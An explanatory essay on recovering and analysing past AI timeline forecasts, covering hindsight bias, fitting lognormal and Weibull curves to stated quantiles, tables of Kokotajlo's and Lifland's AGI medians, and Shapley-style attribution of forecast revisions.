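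Even a clear memory of a reason may be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often can't observe what caused their judgements, so they name a cause that seems plausible. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum.

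Fewer than a third of them mentioned Maier's hint, the swinging cord, even after persistent questions. Some people had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a clue that he had shown to be useless. All of these people credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

Forecasters can make the same kind of mistake. Lifland's tentative explanation for January 2024 is plausible, since GPT-4 came out between his two estimates. But anyone looking at the dates would guess the same thing, so he was right to write "probably".

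People may be especially likely to forget the influence of those around them, because agreeing with friends feels much like being persuaded by evidence. None of Goethals and Reckman's students noticed that a discussion had changed their minds, even though it had just taken place. Lifland suspects that the people around him influenced his mid-2024 revision.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A forecaster who changes her median on the day she sees a surprising model result is probably right about the cause. She can test this by asking herself what she would have said if the result had been different. If she only knows that her view changed at some point during a busy year, she should trust her explanation much less.

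### What helps

Trying harder to remember doesn't seem to help much. Goethals and Reckman's students made large errors even though they knew the researchers could check their answers. In an earlier experiment by Fischhoff, people who knew how events had turned out tried to answer as they would have without that knowledge. Their answers were still closer to those of others who knew the outcome than to those of people who didn't.

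Making an explicit forecast may not give much protection against misremembering one's earlier view, unless the forecaster keeps a copy. Fischhoff and Beyth asked 64 students who hadn't made any predictions before Nixon's trips what they would have said, and compared their answers with the typical forecasts that other students had made in advance. Slightly over 60% of the 64 students made most of their errors in the expected direction, compared with about two thirds of those who were trying to recall real forecasts. This comparison is less sensitive than the main one, because nobody knows what each of the 64 would have predicted.

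Understanding the evidence well doesn't seem to help people notice that it has changed their minds. Wolfe and Williams found that how well students remembered and understood the article was unrelated to how accurately they recalled their original opinion. In a follow-up study, having some people recall their old view before stating their present one made no difference. This suggests that having just stated a new number isn't the only cause of the error, though people may still be anchoring on their new belief.

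Psychologists also recommend considering the opposite, or asking how things could have turned out differently. This makes sense under both explanations of hindsight bias, because it reminds people of facts they overlook once they know the outcome. But a timeline forecast that hasn't yet resolved has no single opposite outcome. A forecaster whose median has moved from 2040 to 2032 could instead list the obstacles that once made 2040 seem right. This might help her recover her old reasons, but it could also lead her to invent good arguments she never considered at the time.

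A written record avoids most of these problems, because a forecaster can look up her original number instead of relying on memory to judge how surprised she should be. The blog post *Hindsight bias* also recommends keeping one, and quotes a later warning from Fischhoff. He argued that people who underestimate their past surprises test their ideas about the world too weakly, and so find little reason to change them.

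She can also use her record to test her memory. Before opening it, she writes down what she thinks her last estimate was and why she made it, then compares her answer with the record. Several comparisons would show whether she tends to remember her old dates as closer to her present one than they were. That would help her judge how far to trust her memory of estimates she never wrote down.

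## How to rebuild an earlier estimate from incomplete records

Many old forecasts survive only in pieces, such as a comment on a forum, an answer to a survey or a remark in an email. A forecaster can often combine the pieces into a rough version of her original distribution:

1. Collect every statement she can date. She should note the day she made each one as well as the period it describes, because a remark from 2025 about her views in 2022 relies on her memory.
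2. Identify the event each statement refers to, and keep different events apart.
3. Turn each statement into a probability by a date. If it contains only words, she should use a range.
4. Fit at least two kinds of curve to these points.
5. State how much the results change when she varies the curve, its starting date and the points themselves.
6. Label every figure. It is recorded if she stated it at the time for the event in question, recalled if she stated it later, and inferred if anyone had to work it out from something else.

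A list of dates without their probabilities can be misleading. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page, gives a "predicted year" for most of its entries. For a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, these years include 2026, which is the non-experts' 10% date, and 2109, which is the AI experts' 90% date. Those dates are 83 years apart, but the non-experts' 90% date was 2060, only 49 years before the experts'. The wiki lists the probabilities in another column, so a careful reader can avoid comparing the wrong dates.

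### Fitting a curve to two quantiles

Late in 2025, Greenblatt wrote that his median for the full automation of AI research had moved during the year from something like January 2032 to January 2034, and his 25% date from perhaps July 2028 to July 2030. The later dates count as recorded because they were his view as he wrote. He had partly reverse engineered the earlier ones from an older comment, so they are partly inferred, and he wasn't sure he would have given exactly those figures for exactly that milestone at the start of the year.

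He also gave figures for an easier milestone, AI that speeds up research as much as if a company's employees worked ten times faster. His median for that was January 2032, the same month as his old median for full automation. Someone who had saved only those two dates, without the events they referred to, would think he hadn't changed his mind.

Two quantiles are just enough to fit a curve with two parameters. If t is the number of years from January 2025, Greenblatt's earlier 25% date is 3.5 and his median is 7. Two common curves for waiting times are:

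Lognormal: F(t) = Φ(ln(t / 7) / σ)

Weibull: F(t) = 1 − 0.5^((t / 7)^k)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both formulas equal 50% at t = 7, and setting F(3.5) to 25% gives σ = 1.03 and k = 1.27. With these values, the Weibull's hazard rate keeps rising, while the lognormal's rises and then slowly falls, so the lognormal has a longer right tail.

| | Lognormal | Weibull |
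|---|---|---|
| Probability by January 2026 | 3% | 6% |
| 10% date | November 2026 | August 2026 |
| Probability by January 2030 | 37% | 36% |
| 75% date | January 2039 | early 2037 |
| 90% date | early 2051 | January 2043 |
| 95% date | end of 2062 | early 2047 |

The curves almost agree about January 2030 because it lies between the two known dates. A cumulative probability can't fall, so any curve through both points must give between 25% and 50% for that month. Even a straight line between the points gives 36%. After the median, a curve only has to rise from 50% towards 100%, and one curve can take decades longer than another to do so without contradicting anything Greenblatt wrote.

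The starting date has a similar effect. If the forecaster assumes that full automation was impossible before January 2026 and starts the lognormal there, the probability by January 2030 is 38%, but the 95% date moves to 2076. If she keeps the original start and sets aside 10% for "never", the probability by January 2030 is still 37%, but there is no 95% date.

For the near term, errors in the two quantiles matter more than the choice of curve. Greenblatt gave his earlier figures loosely. The lognormal gives 43% by January 2030 if his true median was a year earlier than he said and his 25% date six months earlier, and 32% if both were later by the same amounts. A forecaster who wants to know what she thought about 2030 will therefore learn more by looking for better records than by comparing curves.

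The same method works for the late-2025 pair, with time counted from January 2026. Both curves then imply that he gave automation by January 2030 about a 21% chance, down from 36% or 37%.

The later pair also shows how loosely two quantiles constrain the tails. A reader asked Greenblatt what he expected for 2045 and beyond. The lognormal leaves 16% for that period and the Weibull 7%, so only Greenblatt could answer. At the early end, the lognormal gives 1% by the end of February 2027 and the Weibull 4%. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives "powerful AI" by early 2027 a chance of around 6%. The post uses its own definition of the event, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests a fitted curve can easily leave too little probability in the first year or so.

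If Greenblatt's figures are about as accurate as assumed here, the rebuilt distribution is reliable to within about five or six percentage points between the 25% date and the median. The 10% date is a rough guide. The 90% and 95% dates mostly reflect the choice of curve, so it would be wrong to attribute them to him.

### Turning words into probabilities

Old statements often contain words such as "likely" instead of numbers. One reader of the AI Futures Project's published forecast history suggested that the group choose such words more consistently, and pointed to "words of estimative probability", a phrase from a 1964 essay by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent. In 1951, Kent's office had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their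 answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

This is one anecdote about a small group, but its members had discussed the sentence and approved it together. Outside readers had even less information about it.

The best way to convert a word like "likely" into a probability is to find the same person using it next to a number. Otherwise, the forecaster should choose a wide range of probabilities and calculate the median for both ends. For example, Lifland and colleagues wrote on 10 November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would "likely" arrive in 2027. If "likely" means 55% to 80%, and the hazard rate is constant, the median falls between May and November 2027. In a post quoted by thezvi, Lifland also gave his own median as 2027, which is consistent with that range.

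The word "likely" leaves a much wider range of possible medians when the forecast covers a longer period. If someone had written on the same day that an event would "likely" happen by the end of 2050, the same calculation would put their median anywhere between 2037 and 2047.

### How Epoch AI filled in missing quantiles

An Epoch AI literature review put ten AI timelines into one table, with six figures for each: the probability of transformative or general AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the dates by which that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. When a forecast didn't include all six, Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, a common curve for waiting times, to the available figures and read the missing ones off the curve.

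The riskiest case is the forecast by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In August 2021 he gave transformative AI "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. That curve gives 24% by 2030 and reaches 10% in 2024. A gamma curve that starts in 2022 and passes through the same two points gives about 32% by 2036. That is consistent with "more than 10%", but someone who believed 32% would be unlikely to put it that way.

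The gamma curve rises so fast at first because Karnofsky's probability increases by only about 17 points between 2060 and 2100. To match that slow increase, the curve's hazard rate must be highest at the start and fall from then on. But the slow increase could also mean that he thought transformative AI might never come. A lognormal curve through the same two points gives 27% by 2036. If it also leaves 30% for "never", a figure invented for this example, it gives 12%, which is much closer to what he wrote.

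Leaving out "never" can therefore distort the near term as well as the distant future. It did little harm in Greenblatt's case because January 2030 lay between his two known dates, but for Karnofsky, 2030 and 2036 both come before the first point on the curve. Epoch AI warned readers that it expected its fit to miss important parts of his view, but it could have avoided some of the problem by treating "more than 10%" as a minimum and checking whether the curve came out far above it.

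Fitting can also change figures that the forecasters already published. Epoch AI fitted a curve to each of the eight forecasts from Samotsvety, a team of successful competitive forecasters, and combined the curves. Its results differ slightly from the team's own averages. Epoch AI marked the interpolated values in its main tables with italics, which disappear when someone copies a table as plain text. A separate column labeling each figure as recorded or inferred would survive copying.

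### The histories of Kokotajlo and Lifland

The AI Futures Project's history lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median AGI forecasts from 2018 to January 2026. The tables below add the group's later updates and label each entry. The label "Recalled" includes entries where Lifland gives a figure but quotes no statement from the time. In entries from 2026 onward, AGI means TED-AI.

**Kokotajlo**

| Date of estimate | Median for AGI | Basis | Label |
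|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 30% by 2040 for human–machine intelligence parity | Inferred |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 40% by 2040 for high-level machine intelligence | Inferred |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About 50% by 2030 for the "point of no return" | Inferred |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Later remark about his median at the time | Recalled |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | Later remark about when he joined OpenAI | Recalled |
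| December 2022 | 2027 | Remark in February 2025 that it had been 2027 since 2022 | Recalled |
| November 2023 | 2027 | Median for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs | Inferred |
| January 2024 | 2027 | No statement quoted | Recalled |
| February 2024 | 2027 | 50% chance of AGI in about three years | Recorded |
| January 2025 | 2027 | His median year for AGI | Recorded |
| February 2025 | 2028 | His median for AGI | Recorded |
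| April 2025 | 2028 | Median for the "intelligence explosion" | Inferred |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | His median for AGI | Recorded |
| November 2025 | 2030 | "Around 2030" | Recorded |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | His published forecast | Recorded |
| April 2026 | Mid 2029 | "About 1.5 years sooner" than in January | Inferred |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | A reader's account of his online forecast | Inferred |
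| November 2026 | August 2027 to September 2028 | The group's range of 35% to 65% before 2028 | Inferred |

**Lifland**

| Date of estimate | Median for AGI | Basis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Later remark that his view of transformative AI had been like Karnofsky's | Recalled |
| July 2022 | 2050 | His median, with 20% by 2036 | Recorded |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Survey at a workshop | Recorded |
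| Mid-2024 | 2035 | No statement quoted | Recalled |
| December 2024 | 2032 | No statement quoted | Recalled |
| April 2025 | 2031 | His median for a superhuman coder, plus one year | Inferred |
| July 2025 | 2033 | No statement quoted | Recalled |
| November 2025 | 2035 | A linked source | Recorded |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | His published forecast | Recorded |
| April 2026 | Mid 2033 | "About 1.5 years sooner" than in January | Inferred |
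| August 2026 | 2030 or later | Median of about 2030 for SAR | Inferred |
| November 2026 | August 2027 to September 2028 | The group's range of 35% to 65% before 2028 | Inferred |

None of Kokotajlo's first eight entries quotes a median for AGI that he stated at the time, and his median appears to fall by more than forty years over that period. The general direction is probably right, but the size and date of each step are much less certain than a line on a chart suggests.

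### From 30% by 2040 to a median of 2070

In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance by 2040. Lifland wrote that this "maybe means something like 2070 median". Estimating a median from a single early probability requires an assumption about the hazard rate. The table below uses the curves of Lena (rising, then slowly falling hazard rate), Carl (constant) and Fay (falling) from the cure example, each stretched to pass through the stated probability.

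| Curve | Kokotajlo in 2018, 30% by 2040 | Kokotajlo in early 2020, 40% by 2040 | Lifland in July 2022, 20% by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's | 2052 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Carl's | 2061 | 2047 | 2064 |
| Fay's | 2069 | 2050 | 2076 |
| Median in the history | 2070 | 2050 | 2050 |

Lifland's readings of Kokotajlo's two probabilities almost exactly match Fay's curve, although he probably reached them by rough judgment. With a constant hazard rate, the median for 2018 is about 2061. The revision between 2018 and early 2020 could therefore have been anywhere from seven or eight years to twenty.

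Lifland's July 2022 entry is a small test of these curves, because he stated both an early probability and a median. Fay's curve would have placed his median 26 years too late and Carl's curve 14 years too late, while Lena's would have been correct. Kokotajlo's distribution may not have had the same shape as Lifland's, but the result makes 2070 look rather late, so a fair entry for 2018 would be "2050s to about 2070".

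Plotting the probabilities themselves would be better. Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 rose from 30% to 40%. Comparing those numbers requires no assumption about the curve, though the two events are worded slightly differently.

### Different events under one heading

Kokotajlo's forecast changed fastest in 2020, when his median appears to have moved from 2050 to 2030 within a year. The 2050 figure is inferred from a probability for 2040. The 2030 figure refers to the "point of no return", which Mowshowitz describes on thezvi as the time when human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome.

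That point could come before AGI, for example if companies and governments had already committed to a course they couldn't change. It could also come later, if people kept control of very capable AI for some years. If Kokotajlo expected that point to come before AGI, his AGI median in November 2020 was later than 2030, and the step was smaller than it looks. He recalled that his AI median in August 2021 was 2029, which suggests that a large change had happened by then but doesn't show when it happened or in how many steps.

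The entry about remote jobs is much safer to convert, because Kokotajlo's 2023 estimate required AI to automate 99% of fully remote jobs, close to the 95% in the group's test for TED-AI. His median was 2027, and three months later he gave a similar date for AGI. His AGI median of 2028, stated in February 2025, similarly supports converting the "intelligence explosion" entry from that April.

Lifland produced his April 2025 entry by adding a year to his median for a superhuman coder. Adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, so the one-year difference between his December 2024 and April 2025 entries may mean little.

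### Recalled figures and conflicting dates

Two of the entries that put Kokotajlo's median in 2029 rely on remarks he made later. In one of those remarks, he wrote that his median had already been 2029 when he joined OpenAI "in early 2022". But the history's next entry says he joined in late 2022 and his median then dropped to 2027. One of these dates is presumably wrong. The difference affects how long he held the 2029 estimate, and anyone who wants to connect the revision to his new job would first have to establish when he joined.

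A disagreement like this is useful because it shows how accurate the other recalled dates are likely to be. Whoever rebuilds the history should keep both versions and say which one they used.

### The middle of the year

Lifland plots an estimate given only as a year at that year's midpoint, which is sensible because the error can't exceed six months if the forecaster meant a date within that year. But when both the old and new estimates are only years, the calculated size of the revision can be wrong by almost a year. Kokotajlo's move from "2027" to "2028" in February 2025 could have been a shift of a few days, from late December to early January, or of nearly two years.

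The convention can also create small apparent revisions. In August 2025 Kokotajlo gave the end of 2029, which Lifland plotted as 2030.0. In November Kokotajlo said "around 2030", which became 2030.5. He also said his timelines were a bit longer than when the group published *AI 2027* in April, but the half-year increase after August may come entirely from the plotting. Lifland's median seems to move earlier between November 2025 and January 2026, from 2035.5 to 2035.0, possibly for the same reason.

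Sometimes the full statement narrows a forecast to part of a year. In February 2024 Kokotajlo expected to need some money within three years, because that was about when he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50%. This implies a median around February 2027, a few months before the middle of the year. If the record gives only a year, a bar covering the whole year would be more accurate than a dot in the middle.

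### Extending the histories through 2026

The AI Futures Project's public updates for 2026 give AGI medians mainly in charts, so some of the latest entries are less certain than older ones. In April, the group wrote that its TED-AI medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. Subtracting that from the January medians gives mid 2029 for Kokotajlo and mid 2033 for Lifland.

The August estimate comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's update. The reader reported that Kokotajlo's online forecast had a median of November 2028 for TED-AI and December 2028 for SAR, and asked why SAR came second when it should be the easier milestone. Lifland and colleagues later said that Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance before 2029, which supports the reader's SAR figure. The TED-AI figure has no such support, so the table should mark it as inferred.

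In November, the group's range for the probability of TED-AI before 2028 was 35% to 65%. If the hazard rate is constant from 10 November 2026, a forecaster at 35% would have a median of about September 2028, and one at 65% would have a median of about August 2027. The range alone doesn't show where Kokotajlo or Lifland falls within it, so the tables give both the same entry.

Kokotajlo's probability for TED-AI by the end of 2027 is easier to compare. According to the reader's comment, it fell from 25% to 23% in the August update, even though his median appears to have shifted to a date several months earlier. In November it was at least 35%, because that was the lowest figure in the group's range. The conditions differ slightly, but the increase of at least 12 points doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

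## How to divide a revision among its causes

Once a forecaster has two comparable estimates, she can ask how much each cause contributed to the difference. The simplest answer is a list of reasons. Cotra published an unusually detailed one in 2022, about two years after finishing her report on when transformative AI would arrive. The report estimated how much computing power training such an AI would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when a developer could afford it.

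| | 2020 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% date | 2036 | 2030 |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Probability by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Probability by 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Cotra gave these reasons for the earlier dates, roughly in order of importance:

1. AI that automates most AI research would be enough to transform the world, because it could then quickly build AI that automates the rest of science. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost any remote job.
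2. Such an AI might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability she had expected to be very expensive to train.
3. She gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a human brain would suffice.
4. Profits from early AI products, and AI's own help with research, could speed up progress in chips and algorithms beyond past trends.
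5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled.
6. AI had advanced faster on some benchmarks than forecasters predicted.
7. She had underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of almost ten.

She also had reasons to expect later dates, though she thought them much weaker. Companies had made less commercial use of language models than she expected, and DeepMind researchers had found that, to make the best use of computing power, a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed.

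A reader objected that the DeepMind result should bring the date forward, since it showed how to get a better model from the same computing power. Both views make sense. Cotra's method sets the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so needing more data increases the computing power required for training and pushes the date back. Someone who instead sets how well the model must perform would find that training takes less computing power, and could list the same result as a reason for an earlier date.

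### Cotra's likelihood ratios

Cotra measured the size of her revision by comparing odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and dividing the new odds by the old gives:

By 2036: (0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

By 2050: (0.60 / 0.40) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 1.5

She interpreted the first figure as a likelihood ratio, meaning that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as probable if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The ratio for 2050 is smaller because her revision mostly moved probability from later to earlier years within the period up to 2050. The years up to 2036 gained 20 percentage points, while the years from 2036 to 2050 lost 10.

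Likelihood ratios are convenient for dividing a revision because the ratios of independent reasons multiply. Suppose one reason has a ratio of 2 and another a ratio of 1.5. Together they have a ratio of 3, which raises a forecast of 15% to about 35%. In percentage points, the stronger reason contributes 11 if the forecaster applies it first and 14 if she applies it second. In log-odds, it accounts for 63% of the change in either order, because log 2 is 63% of log 3.

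Cotra ranked the reasons for her revision but gave a ratio only for the whole revision, not for each reason. Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. This changed the event she was forecasting, so it isn't evidence in the usual sense, and it accounts for an unknown part of the factor of three.

The effect of the correction to computing costs is easier to measure. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, an almost tenfold head start shortens the forecast by a little under two years, or by more if growth slows before transformative AI arrives. The correction, which is last on her list, may therefore explain almost a fifth of the ten-year shift.

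### Changing one input at a time

A forecaster with an explicit model can measure how much each changed input contributed to a revision. She starts with the old inputs, changes one to its new value, reruns the model and notes how far the date moves.

Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision included two changes that suit this method. The AI Futures Project reports that he cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder (AC) from three years to one.

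In a toy model, the wait for AC is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose the old forecast had ten doublings left at 5.5 months each, for a wait of 55 months. Dividing the required horizon by three removes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, doublings. The doubling time also falls to 4 months, so the new wait is 8.42 × 4, or 33.7 months. Together the two changes shorten the wait by 21.3 months, but the share attributed to each depends on which one the forecaster makes first.

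| Order | Months saved by faster doubling | Months saved by the lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time first | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Requirement first | 12.6 | 8.7 |
| Average | 13.8 | 7.5 |

Faster doubling saves 1.5 months on every remaining doubling. If the forecaster lowers the requirement first, fewer doublings remain, so faster doubling saves less time. About 2.4 months of the total come from the two changes acting together, and she will attribute them to whichever change she makes first.

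Averaging over the orders splits those 2.4 months equally. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, and the average for each cause is its Shapley value. If f(a, b) is the wait with doubling time a and b doublings left, and a′ and b′ are the new values, the contribution of the doubling time is:

½ [f(a, b) − f(a′, b)] + ½ [f(a, b′) − f(a′, b′)] = ½ (55 − 40) + ½ (46.3 − 33.7) = 13.8

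Four inputs can be updated in 24 orders, but the forecaster needs to run the model only 16 times, once for each combination of old and new values. The contributions always add up to the whole revision, which is the method's main advantage.

The equal split is only a convention. If a forecaster changed one input in February and the other in March, and published a date each time, the order of the changes is a better guide to what happened. In a model as simple as this one, she can also avoid the problem by reporting percentages. Faster doubling cuts the wait by 27% and the lower requirement cuts it by 16%, whichever is applied first.

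### How the real model differs

The ten doublings are invented, and a more realistic number changes the split. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is 13.7 doublings away. Faster doubling would then shorten the forecast by 19.4 months on average, while the lower requirement would still shorten it by 7.5.

With that number of doublings, the toy model puts AC in early 2032 using Kokotajlo's old inputs and at the end of 2029 using his new ones. His actual medians moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The toy model gives later dates partly because it holds the doubling time constant, whereas the AI Futures Project's model allows each doubling to come faster than the one before. People disagree strongly about how much faster.

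The real model also uses the time horizon less directly. It estimates how much effective compute an AC would need and how quickly effective compute will grow, taking into account the supply of computing power, the number of researchers and the help they get from AI. Each input is a range of values rather than a single number. So the 13.8 and 7.5 months illustrate the method but are not estimates of what moved Kokotajlo's forecast. Anyone can run the substitution on the full model by entering their own inputs on the project's website.

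Lifland's revision shows why this would be worth doing. He cut the doubling time by less than Kokotajlo did, to 4.5 months, and the project's list includes no change to his required horizon. Yet his median for AC moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, from early 2032 to mid 2030. Perhaps the new test results mattered more than the list suggests, or perhaps faster doubling shortens a longer forecast by more.

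Substitution can also explain why an old forecast went wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes two changes to Cotra's 2020 model. In 2023 Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's more recent figures, and the median moved to 2030. In that order, the structural change accounts for ten years of the revision and the better data accounts for thirteen. Putting Epoch AI's figures into Cotra's original model first might give a different split.

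Most of the effect of the new data came from one input, the rate at which better algorithms make training more efficient. Cotra and Davidson had expected a gain of about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's figure was 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that gap accounts for about three quarters of the difference between their growth rate for effective compute (3.6-fold a year) and Epoch AI's (10.7-fold). Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Forecasters can learn which inputs deserve the most work by trying a few different values before publishing.

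### Separating new data from new modelling

When a forecaster replaces her model, she usually updates her data too. To separate the effects of the two changes, she needs four runs, with each version of the model run on both the old and the new data. Suppose the tunnel forecaster rebuilds her model during 2027 and gets these medians.

| | Data up to January | Data up to December |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | March 2031 | September 2030 |
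| New model | March 2033 | June 2032 |

Her published median moves 15 months later, from March 2031 to June 2032. The year's new data moved the date earlier, by six months in the old model and nine in the new one, while switching to the new model moved it 21 to 24 months later. Someone who saw only the two published dates would probably assume that the digging had gone badly, even though the data were encouraging.

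The AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model that December, and attributed the resulting forecast revision more to changes in modelling than to new data. For example, it lowered its estimate of early research speed-ups because it reasoned differently about the future, which it could have done without any news from 2025.

The size of the change is uncertain. Lifland's median was December 2028 for a superhuman coder in the April model and late 2030 for full coding automation in the December model, about two years later. The group puts the difference between the models at three to five years. The superhuman coder was a somewhat more demanding milestone, so subtracting one date from the other understates how far the forecast moved.

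New data are relevant to anyone's forecast, but a correction to a model matters mainly to people who relied on that model or who find the argument for the correction convincing.

### The August 2026 revision

In August 2026 the group added two new ways to estimate when AC would arrive. One extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI, and the other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The group gave uplift the most weight, partly because the level that corresponds to AC is clearer for uplift than for revenue or time horizons.

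Kokotajlo's median moved from mid 2028 to November 2027 in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but the new methods probably weren't the direct cause. He reports that all three methods gave basically the same answer. If so, using time horizons alone would have produced nearly the same date, and most of the roughly seven months must then come from new inputs, other changes to the model or the new assumption of no slowdown. He gives a size for only one adjustment, which moved the model's date one month earlier because progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would bring AC in mid 2027.

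Some other changes pushed in the opposite direction. The group corrected an approximation that ignored the help AI was already giving researchers, which had made the model's predicted progress too fast. It also began accounting for the time needed to retrain an AI model with each new algorithm, which makes a very quick step from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) less likely. That may be why Kokotajlo's reported probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 fell slightly even though his median moved earlier.

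The group also published a simpler uplift model that anyone can check by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. That is 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, using other figures from the update.

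| Change | Wait | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 months | |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic staff surveys after a correction | 14.9 months | 6.4 months earlier |
| Uplift of 4x today, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13.3 months | 7.9 months earlier |
| Uplift of 1.04x today, the low end of a METR study | 44.5 months | 23.2 months later |
| Uplift of 32x at AC, the full model's median | 24.8 months | 3.5 months later |

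Present uplift is the biggest source of uncertainty, even though it is the only one of the three inputs that somebody could measure today. The survey and the METR study give dates more than two and a half years apart. The surveyed staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If Kokotajlo's date from this model changes again, the first thing to check is whether his estimate of present uplift has changed.

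### Greenblatt's two revisions

Greenblatt explains his revisions by judgement, without running a model. In August 2025 he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. The odds fell by almost half for the earlier date but by less than a fifth for the later one.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why the two figures moved by different amounts. Greenblatt had thought that AI might advance very fast in 2025, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, horizons doubled about every 135 days, faster than the long-run average of 210 but without any very large jumps. He took this as strong evidence against the earliest dates. It also made him more confident that fairly fast progress would continue, which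 partly offset the fall in his probability of automation by 2033.

He then broke the 15% into steps. To reach full automation by 2029, AI would probably need an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, and he gave that about a 25% chance. It would then still have to automate research engineering, which he expected to take well over a year, and then the rest of AI research. He wrote that at the start of 2025 he had thought the one-month horizon much more likely, but he didn't give the earlier probability, which readers would need to calculate how much of the fall came from that step.

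The size of the total revision was also uncertain. In August, Greenblatt put his median at the start of the year at about the start of 2033. A few months later, he put that same median at around January 2032. The later account makes his revision during 2025 about a year larger, and a breakdown of the revision by cause can't be more precise than the estimate of its total size.

In spring 2026 he moved in the other direction, raising his probability for the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Part of the increase came from switching to a slightly easier milestone. His probability under the old definition was about 26%, so the new definition accounts for roughly four of the fifteen percentage points and his change of view for the other eleven.

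Redwood Research lists four main reasons for the change of view. Several new models in a row had beaten the forecaster's expectations. He had seen AIs complete software projects that would take a person months or years. He had also found that better scaffolding, the software that organises an AI's work, helped more on very large tasks than he had thought. Finally, he expected much larger training runs in 2026. This last reason is itself a forecast, so if those runs disappoint, he can remove that part of the revision and keep the rest, provided he knows how large that part was.

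Greenblatt also lists evidence against his revision. AIs still showed poor judgement on tasks that are hard to check, and their judgement there was improving much more slowly than their other abilities. Including such evidence makes the list more useful, because a net change of eleven points could combine a large increase with a moderate decrease.

### How economists attribute a revision

Economists have a more formal method. The first official estimate of US GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends, so central banks estimate GDP from figures that appear sooner, such as business surveys and industrial output. This is called nowcasting, and the estimate can change several times a week.

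Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, describe models that forecast every one of these figures as well as GDP. When a figure comes out, its "news" is the difference between the figure and the model's forecast of it. The revision to the GDP estimate is the weighted sum of the news:

New estimate − old estimate = Σ weight × (published figure − forecast of that figure)

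In this invented example, a model forecasts that the economy will grow by 0.40% this quarter, and three figures come out on the same day.

| Release | Forecast | Published | News | Weight | Effect on GDP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business survey index | 52 | 50 | −2 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Growth in industrial output, % | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Growth in retail sales, % | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 | 0.10 | +0.03 |

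The estimate falls by 0.19 percentage points to 0.21%. Industrial output grew, but it lowers the estimate because it grew less than the model had forecast. For the same reason, new research on AI's skill at choosing experiments led Lifland to raise one of his model's inputs in August 2026 but did not change Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's figure was already higher, so the result did not surprise him.

The weights depend on how closely each series has followed GDP in the past and on the data already in the model. Surveys matter most early in the quarter, before output figures are available. Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets*, derived the relationship between the news and the revision, including when several figures are published at once.

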